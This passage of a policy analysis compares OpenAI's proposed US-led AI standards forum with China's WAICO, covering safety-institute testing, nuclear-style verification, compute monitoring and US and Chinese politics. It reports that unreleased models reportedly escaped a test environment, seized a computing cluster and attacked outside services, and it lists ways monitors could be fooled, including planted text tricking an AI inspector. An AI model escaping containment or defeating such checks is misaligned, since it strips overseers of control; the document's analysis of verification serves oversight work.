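| Safety standards for frontier models | A core task | Not announced, though "safe" AI is an official aim |
| Testing models | Through CAISI and institutes abroad | Not announced |
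| Analysis of capabilities and risks | By impartial experts | Not announced |
| Incident reporting | Common standards, proposed in September | Not announced |
| Restraint on racing | A stated aim, with no method | Not announced |
| Access to AI | For those who follow the rules | For members generally |
| Training people | Not proposed | First priority |
| Open-source development | Not proposed | Encouraged |
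| Inspections | The nuclear agency is a model, but no powers are specified | Not announced |

The two bodies overlap most clearly on access to AI, where they could interfere with each other. For example, a WAICO project could publish the weights of a model similar to one the forum had judged too dangerous to share. They overlap less on rules, because a laboratory can't comply with an aim such as "safe" AI until someone turns it into a test.

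The two bodies could complement each other, with OpenAI's handling safety and WAICO handling development. Kenya already comes close to using both, since it has signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to the existing network of AI safety institutes. But this division of labor could leave the models of China's frontier laboratories untested. WAICO has announced no plans to test them, and OpenAI's body could do so only if China joined or the developers published them. Neither Altman's formula nor Xinhua's summary of WAICO mentions military AI.

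### The network that already exists

When Lehane suggested connecting CAISI with safety institutes abroad, CAISI already belonged to a network of them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain became its coordinator.

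The network's new name drops the word "safety", and its work has also become more technical. After CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests and rigorous measurement.

OpenAI's plan would therefore give an existing network more to do. The work has three stages, and the institutes have made more progress on some than on others.

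The institutes begin by agreeing on test methods, because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one writes better prompts or allows it more attempts. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, use the same scoring rules for every model, and check automated grades against human ones. It covers only existing automated tests and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. A body that had to decide whether a model was too dangerous would need most of these.

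The next stage is to run tests together. The network has published three joint exercises, and the latest, from July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. For Singapore's part, the institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them into eight other languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to a fraudulent transfer moved no real money.

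Singapore then ran two models through the tasks, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. Two other models graded the results, followed by human annotators, and each institute analyzed its own languages. The main measures were the share of tasks an agent handled safely and how often the human and automated graders disagreed. Seah and colleagues identify the models only as A, B, C and D, and explain that the purpose was to improve test methods. The exercise was good practice for joint evaluation, but governments could not learn from it whether a particular product was safe.

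*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three. Automated grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If OpenAI's body worked this way with CAISI at the center, most members would be commenting on tests that someone else designed and ran.

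The last stage, exchanging results, is the most sensitive. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports, so two close allies can share results. Ten or more governments would find it harder. A detailed report on how a model helped plan a cyberattack could help an attacker. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test data and successful ways around safeguards, according to AISI. Members would then have to take some of the most important findings on trust.

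The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that American withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems a little too harsh, since the Americans have stayed involved in writing the methods. CAISI hosted the meeting in December 2025, and the July 2026 guide builds on a NIST document. But OpenAI's proposal most needs joint testing from the network, and the network had published no joint exercise for more than a year.

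### China's absence from the network

No Chinese institution belongs to the network. The July 2025 exercise included Mandarin, but no institute from mainland China took part. One candidate for membership is the China AI Safety and Development Association. China launched it in February 2025, and it describes itself as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The association held a closed-door discussion of frontier safety testing and standards during the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

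Tanner and colleagues report that ten days earlier, in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The invitation was separate from WAICO. Chinese experts are therefore working on the same problems as the network, through their own channels. Joint work on test methods would be a fairly modest way to include them, because neither side would have to hand over an unreleased model.

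Even with China as a member, the network would test only the models that developers chose to provide. Governments would also need a way to verify whether a laboratory had built something it didn't disclose, and the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is difficult on this point.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear inspections are largely a form of bookkeeping. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium each site holds, and inspectors check whether the quantities add up. For a given period they calculate

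unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 508 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors must decide whether this is measurement error or theft. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

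Nuclear inspectors count and weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that reveal what a plant has made. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. These methods work because nuclear material has mass, gives off characteristic radiation, can't be copied and takes large, specialized plants to make.

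The method still has limits. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras and seals. Bookkeeping also covers only what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

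### Why AI is harder to observe

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear material. They are physical objects, a few companies make nearly all the best ones, and frontier developers use them by the tens of thousands. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data center learns only what the owner could do with them, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

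A rule could instead limit the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% efficiency over 90 days, one chip would complete about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching that threshold would take about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as a small city, so a foreign government could probably find the site.

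Algorithmic progress undermines this kind of limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2026 report that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model with 3,200 chips a year later and with 320 the year after. Those 320 chips would use less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large office building. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon be regulating thousands of ordinary data centers. Monitoring big sites would therefore help catch the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, but would be much less useful against later ones.

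The discoveries behind this progress are even harder to observe. An efficient new training method may be a few pages of code, and a researcher who remembers the idea can take it to another company.

A trained model is a file. With a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, it takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, an inventory check can detect the shortfall, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing and the owner may not notice the theft.

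### What monitoring could and could not detect

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. IFP's report responding to the letter describes four technologies that could help states check each other's data centers.

| Method | What it could show | What could defeat it |
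|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Whether chips are probably training a model or running a finished one | Disguised workloads or tampering with the meter |
| Security features in chips | Facts about the code a chip has run, without revealing the data | Flaws in the chip, or older chips that lack the features |
| Spot checks that repeat part of a computation | Whether a sample of the work matches what the operator declared | Work that the operator never declared |
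| An AI inspector that reads private records, answers a narrow question and then erases its memory | Whether the records show a breach | Text planted to trick the inspecting model |

Power meters could help inspectors tell whether a data center is training a model or running a finished one. In the main phase of training, thousands of chips work in step, so the data center's power use rises and falls in large peaks. Running a finished model for customers usually takes less power and takes it more evenly. IFP regards it as an open question whether meters would still work against an operator trying to evade detection. Developers also now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results. The model generates large amounts of text in the process, as it would for customers, which probably makes the two power patterns harder to tell apart.

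In a spot check, the inspecting side would repeat a small, random part of the declared computation and compare the answers. As with tax audits, inspectors don't need to check everything if the chance of a check is enough to deter cheating. Spot checks could catch an operator who had lied about a job in the records, but they would miss a data center that the operator had left out of them.

None of the four methods would find an undeclared data center. IFP would give that job to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales. The nuclear agency also receives intelligence from its members. But an international body would have trouble persuading China that an accusation based on American intelligence was fair, or persuading the United States to trust one based on Chinese intelligence.

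The technologies are also far from ready. By an optimistic count in IFP's report, barely 50 people work on AI verification, and most of the promising ideas don't yet have working prototypes. IFP wants companies and the government to build a fully verifiable data center and to hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. It believes that, for now, a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Either could reveal or cost so much that neither power is likely to agree to it except in a crisis.

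Even a perfect meter wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Inspectors could establish that a company had carried out a large training run, but someone would then have to test the model, and that would depend on the safety institutes and their methods.

### If a laboratory crosses the line

Suppose the members of each body agree that no one should continue developing a model without strict safeguards if it can break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. IFP gives this kind of threshold as an example, though no international body has adopted one. Suppose a laboratory in a member state then trains such a model and keeps it for internal use.

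In OpenAI's body, the laboratory's own staff would learn of the result first. The national safety institute would learn of it if the laboratory reported it or submitted the model for testing. OpenAI's plan for American law requires a CAISI evaluation only before public release, so a company could use the model internally for some time without triggering one. This gap is serious because, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Foreign members would hear of the result through the national institute, and a government would want to classify a finding about encryption.

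It is unclear who would then decide what to do. OpenAI has not proposed giving the forum power to stop a project. If the laboratory were American, the company would decide, although the US government could intervene as it did with Anthropic's models in June. If the laboratory were Chinese and China had joined, the Chinese government would decide. The only penalty Altman proposes is losing access to technology, which would matter little to a laboratory that had just built a model this powerful.

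In WAICO, the laboratory would almost certainly be Chinese. The Chinese government might learn of the model through its own regulators. The official accounts mention no obligation for it to tell WAICO, and no inspectors or penalties. If another member heard about the model, it could presumably ask for a discussion in Shanghai. China could accept advice from the other members, but it would still make the decision itself. WAICO might develop stronger procedures later.

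Copying the nuclear agency in full would make the outcome clearer but not necessarily better. Its inspectors report to the director general, who informs the board, and the board can refer a country to the UN Security Council. The board did this with Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. But the United States and China can each veto Council sanctions, so a referral could lead to penalties against a laboratory in Kenya or Brazil but not against one in California or Beijing, unless its own government agreed.

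A milder consequence might therefore be more useful. IFP suggests that a developer that crosses a threshold should move chips and researchers from automated AI research to safety work or practical applications. The company could keep earning money from its existing models, so its government would have less reason to protect it. Other countries would still need to know whether the chips had been reassigned, which they might eventually be able to verify with power meters and spot checks.

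### Wheeler's condition and the case for starting sooner

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments should accept the laboratories' offer to help write standards, but only if the standards also cover companies' behavior, governments and civil society help write them, and compliance is mandatory. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he agrees that companies have a legitimate reason to want one set of rules across many countries. But he worries that they would prefer technical standards, about how products connect and work, and that governments would then appear to have acted without changing how the companies behave. The behavioral standards he wants include audits and fair access to computing power for smaller developers.

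Wheeler's models are the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets rules for banks. He credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974, and its stricter Basel III standard came after the crisis. The mistake doesn't affect his main point. Neither body rests on a treaty, yet banks can't safely ignore either. National regulators turn the Basel rules into law, and foreign banks avoid countries on the Task Force's blacklist. China belongs to both bodies, so Beijing has accepted this kind of arrangement before.

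These precedents are strong evidence that a forum can get countries to follow its standards without a treaty, but weaker evidence that it could discipline a great power. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it. American regulators had still not adopted the last part of Basel III in 2025, two years after the agreed starting date. Bank supervisors can also examine a bank's books, whereas most AI regulators do not yet have a comparable power.

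Lehane answered the general point in September without naming Wheeler. He said that industry standards should complement federal law, but thought waiting too long was now riskier than taking an imperfect first step. He proposed that laboratories start by monitoring their own models for behavior that breaks human instructions. Companies would also promptly notify anyone whose systems a model had broken into. Laboratories could begin this within weeks.

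Speed is an advantage because a treaty drafted for today's models could be out of date before it took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took effect about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech proposing the agency. The UN's scientific panel reported that the length of software task AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held, it would double at least six times in three and a half years, an increase of at least 64-fold.

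Voluntary promises have a mixed record. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, American and Chinese companies signed the same set of safety commitments, which no treaty had achieved. They promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025, but several missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

Lehane's argument is most convincing for tasks such as developing common test methods and sharing early warnings, which benefit each participating laboratory even if a few rivals stay out. It is weaker for slowing down, because a laboratory that keeps its promise falls behind one that secretly breaks it, and no one can yet reliably tell them apart. A voluntary forum could start work on test methods and warnings now, and fund the research needed to verify a slowdown. If it promised to prevent racing before it could check compliance, Wheeler's objection would apply in full.

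## Whether Washington would accept either body

The Trump administration organizes other governments around AI when the United States leads, the partners are friendly and the commitments aren't binding. It would probably accept a version of OpenAI's body on those terms, but that version would exclude China and lack most of the power to slow AI development. The administration is very unlikely to join WAICO.

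### What officials have said since July 2025

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and has a policy section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". These bodies included the UN, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House complained that too many of their efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

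The White House told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in these bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It did not propose leaving them. It also supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI, which would allow a US-led forum of allies. A forum with China as a full member would be much harder to reconcile with the plan, because it would give China influence inside an American project.

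The White House's plan most resembles Altman's forum in how it would share technology. The White House wanted to export American hardware, models, software and standards to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* predicts that Washington will favor countries that align their export controls against US adversaries. Altman would also offer technology to countries that follow rules, but his rules would cover safety, while the alliance's most important rule would be to keep advanced technology away from China.

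In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He preferred "dealmaking and diplomacy", and listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects the two positions, reasoning that a government that doubts AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to want worldwide rules to prevent one.

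The rejection was broader five months later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026): "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios said that governance had to be local, and warned governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also said that the world had left nuclear power unrealized for decades, and that fear must not hold AI back in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, OpenAI's preferred precedent, may therefore not appeal to him.

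The administration's actions have been less absolute than its statements. Like China, the United States endorsed the India summit's voluntary declaration. That same month, it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Kratsios accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". But Tanner and colleagues report that when the dialogue met in July, Katie Strickland, one of Kratsios's senior advisers, went to Geneva and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Washington evidently prefers to be represented even at meetings it dislikes.

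### Leaving some organizations and founding others

Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization on the first day of his second term. He then decided that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered it to withdraw from 66 more organizations, 31 of them linked to the UN. The list included the UN climate convention and two small groups that deal with technology, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

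The US withdrawals from international organizations did not include the International Atomic Energy Agency or the International Telecommunication Union. The Associated Press reported at the time that officials wanted to concentrate on standard-setting agencies where the United States competes with China. The withdrawals strongly suggest that Washington would reject new commitments on climate or culture, but they are weaker evidence that it would reject a technical body that could favor American standards.

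Trump is also willing to found organizations. In January 2026 he launched the Board of Peace, which grew out of his plan for Gaza. Its charter names Trump as chairman, requires the chairman's approval for decisions, and offers a permanent seat to countries that pay $1 billion. China did not join, but Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Uzbekistan signed the charter at the launch and the WAICO agreement six months later.

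The Board of Peace is good evidence that Trump does not object in principle to a new international organization. It also suggests that by "US-led" he might mean something different from the nuclear agency OpenAI's executives cite, in which the United States has one of the 35 votes on the governing board. Nothing in the Board of Peace's charter resembles that arrangement.

### What Washington has built instead

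On AI, the administration has preferred declarations and voluntary promises to organizations. None of the arrangements below is a treaty.

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 signatories at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 signatories | Light regulation, investment and exports |
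| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | The US government and 6 companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 governments | Working groups on technology and supply chains |

Pax Silica is the most important of these. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates joined before the Washington summit in June 2026, judging from the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Ten more partners joined at the summit, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts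 25 by August.

The coalition has therefore grown about as quickly as WAICO, and its members make far more of the world's advanced technology than WAICO's do. But Pax Silica's members joined to secure supplies, not to restrain AI. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as a way to strengthen supply chains and coordinate with "trusted allies and partners". Much of its purpose is to reduce dependence on China, so Washington could hardly admit China without changing that purpose.

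The separate statement on AI opportunity is even further from OpenAI's idea. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories want to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and explore exporting AI technology together. The statement shows what the United States asked for when it had 34 partners ready to sign, although a government could sign it and also support safety testing.

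### How much money is behind Pax Silica

In March 2026 Helberg said that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reports that the other participants would include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and that the consortium would have as much as $1 trillion in assets under management. That figure covers everything the investors manage, not just what they have promised to Pax Silica, and the American contribution would equal 0.025% of it.

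The American money is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent. Tanner and colleagues write that the fund repurposes money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, so at least some of it probably needed no new vote.

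The first project they describe is a digital system to verify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports. The State Department invited bids in July for grants of up to $50 million each. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner or a start date. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that the coalition needs concrete investments by its first anniversary, in December 2026, to be credible.

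China faces a similar complaint about WAICO. Both governments have found it easier to collect signatures than to open something that works.

### The November pact with nine allies

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times reports that the signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The declaration covers economic coercion and unauthorized technology transfers, which are standard American complaints about Beijing, but it doesn't name China.

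The ten signatories are a smaller and closer group than Pax Silica as a whole. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined the coalition in June but are not on the November list. Washington could quickly start a forum on AI standards by giving the job to one of the five groups. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea already belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so half of the signatories could contribute experienced testers along with CAISI.

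That would literally be a US-led international forum, but it would fall short of the body Lehane described in May. China would have no seat, and none of the announced working groups covers testing frontier models or reporting incidents.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's language about AI risk changed in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that he then posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that the Justice Department could prosecute misuse under existing law.

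On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and also reports Trump's refusal to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

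In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Washington's position has changed, but mostly on domestic policy. OpenAI's June blueprint for American law included outside auditors, and by February the government may have minimum standards it could promote abroad. That would give a US-led forum something to discuss. But Trump's condition about China rules out any limit that binds American companies and not Chinese ones, which makes a forum that could slow development harder for him to accept. A limit on both countries' companies would meet the condition in principle, but it would require the cooperation on safety that he had just refused.

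On 19 November, the president told leaders of other governments that he opposed robust regulation in any form. He would have been unlikely to say this to them if he had been preparing to invite their governments into a standards body.

### Washington's answer to OpenAI

Claims Journal reports that the White House did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about Lehane's idea in May. The closest thing to a reply is Trump's speech to the General Assembly, given the day after OpenAI called for global technical standards under American leadership, though he probably wasn't answering OpenAI. He objected to a scheme that would control AI from outside the United States, and OpenAI could say that standards written in Washington would do the opposite.

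Washington could plausibly accept the September proposal, in which safety institutes would agree on measurements and incident reports through CAISI. The Action Plan had already assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and CSIS notes that the administration's 2025 order on AI exports aimed to spread American standards and governance models as well as products. The administration therefore has little reason to refuse a network that adopts CAISI's methods.

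The defense is less convincing for the forum Altman proposed in July. To check the laboratories and prevent unsafe racing, its members must be able to deliver unwelcome judgments to an American company. Kratsios would see that as the centralized control he rejected in 2025. The administration could therefore accept the parts of OpenAI's proposal that spread American methods, but would probably resist those that gave foreigners a say over American models.

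### Whether the United States would join WAICO

The administration seems very unlikely to join an organization that China proposed, hosts and will probably fund, because the Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence. WAICO would also have difficulty overcoming both of Kratsios's objections. Members would give up little self-determination because their obligations would be light, but he could easily dismiss the organization as symbolic for the same reason.

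The United States also offers much of the help that WAICO promises. In India, Kratsios announced a program to fit partner countries' technology companies into the American system, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps. He also announced financing from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund. These programs promote American technology exports, while WAICO could help Chinese suppliers in the same countries, so the United States would be paying dues to a competitor if it joined.

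The United States was wary of Chinese-founded organizations before Trump became president. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but Britain, Germany and France joined anyway in 2015. A different president would probably be more polite about WAICO but might well reach the same decision.

As a member of WAICO, the United States could read its drafts, vote against standards it disliked and talk regularly to dozens of developing countries that want AI. The Action Plan used the same reasoning for the International Telecommunication Union, but the United States already belonged to that agency, whose standards affect telecommunications products around the world. WAICO has issued no standards, and American membership would give it legitimacy that China has not yet been able to win for it. Washington could get much of the benefit by sending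 an observer, if the founding agreement permits observers. The case for membership would be stronger if WAICO began writing standards that other countries used.

### What the Senate would have to approve

To join either body by treaty, a president would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, that is 67, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both.

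The Senate approved the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute in June 1957, by 67 votes to 19. Senators were worried about future changes, so they attached a condition that the United States would leave the agency if the Statute was amended and the Senate formally refused its consent to the amendment. The Senate would have even more reason to attach such a condition to an AI organization, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology and member countries would probably want to revise the rules often.

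Congress can also authorize membership through an ordinary law, as it did for the International Monetary Fund in 1945 and the World Health Organization in 1948. That takes majorities in both houses, although in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. For a non-binding forum, the president needs no vote from Congress. Washington could set up Altman's forum this way, and the president could sign immediately.

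If a president takes an easier route that bypasses Congress, the next president can end the arrangement the same way, and Congress would still control the funding. Even a treaty doesn't prevent withdrawal, since presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. The United States has decided to leave UNESCO three times and has rejoined twice. Countries that depended on an American forum for access to AI would have to consider that record.

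Inspections would almost certainly require Congress to pass a law. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes China and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The following year, Congress passed a law that set out how inspectors could get a warrant if a company refused entry and allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

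The precedent shows that senators will accept foreign inspectors in American companies. But almost any serious inspection of a frontier laboratory could touch on national security, so a similar national security exception for AI would let the president refuse the most important inspections. Other members, including China, would presumably want the same right.

### Hostility in Congress to sharing with China

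Since 2011, Congress has limited scientific cooperation with China through a condition in its annual spending laws known as the Wolf Amendment. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, from using their funds to coordinate bilaterally with China unless they have specific authorization or certify to Congress that the work poses no security risk.

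The amendment applies to bilateral work, so it would not by itself stop American officials from meeting Chinese officials in a larger forum. It also does not cover CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. But Congress could easily add a similar condition for CAISI, and a proposal to share test results with Beijing would give it an obvious reason to do so.

Support for strict safety rules doesn't imply support for working with China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China's. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI systems. Hawley could vote for OpenAI's domestic plan and against its international one without contradicting himself.

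Congress has been more comfortable with allied coalitions. According to Bureaucracy Times, a Senate committee's explanatory statement on the 2027 budget calls for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. The committee wanted a clearer plan for the coalition and was not opposing it.

### The dispute over distillation

Sharing is even harder to defend given American complaints about distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

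In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary heavy users. Kratsios alluded to the issue in India that month, saying American companies recognized "the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' supposed breakthroughs.

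Three US security agencies made the accusation official in September, when they named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, TNW reported. The agencies called the distillation "industrial-scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. The technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to get around the terms of service.

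OpenAI's body would be hard for Washington to accept because members could use their access to a model to distill it. If China joined Altman's forum, followed the rules and received American models, its developers could collect the models' answers without false accounts. The forum could forbid distillation and monitor members' use, but officials who already believe that Chinese companies break such rules would put little trust in a promise to comply. Joint testing is less risky, because an evaluation needs far fewer answers than a training run and American staff could run the model themselves.

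A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two other sources, both familiar with Chinese developers, called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States can protect its lead by blocking access to American models, and has less need of an agreement with China. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers will keep advancing even after American companies close the false accounts, and refusing to negotiate will gain Washington much less time.

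### Why Washington could still agree

The administration has sometimes been more open to cooperation in practice than in its speeches. In the same week that Trump denounced a "globalist scheme", his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of serious AI incidents. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. A notification channel is far short of an organization, but the officials who offered it cannot have regarded all cooperation with Beijing as surrender.

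Some AI companies are also asking for rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council a series of steps that would suit a reluctant government. According to Roytburg, he would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Employees of the laboratories had already asked Washington for international action in their July letter. However, Roytburg notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not share the other executives' view, and that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing.

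Trump's hostility to global governance could even help him get an AI agreement through the Senate. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The Senate approved it 93 to 5. Senators had less reason to suspect Reagan of giving too much away than they would have had with a more conciliatory president. If Trump told Republicans that an AI agreement protected the American lead, many of them would probably believe him, and most Democrats who wanted stronger safety rules would find it hard to vote no.

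A crisis could change opinion in Washington quickly. In September 1963, eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and both Cold War treaties restricted things each side could observe or count. A serious AI incident might make Trump and the Senate willing to accept an agreement with China, but they would still have no reliable way to check whether a Chinese laboratory was complying.

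## Whether Beijing would accept a US-led body

Chinese officials do not appear to have answered OpenAI's proposal publicly in May, July or September 2026. This is not surprising, since the foreign ministry mostly responds to governments and no government has made the proposal. But officials' comments on many related matters suggest that China would almost certainly refuse to join a body that called itself US-led, though it might join one that did similar work under equal rules.

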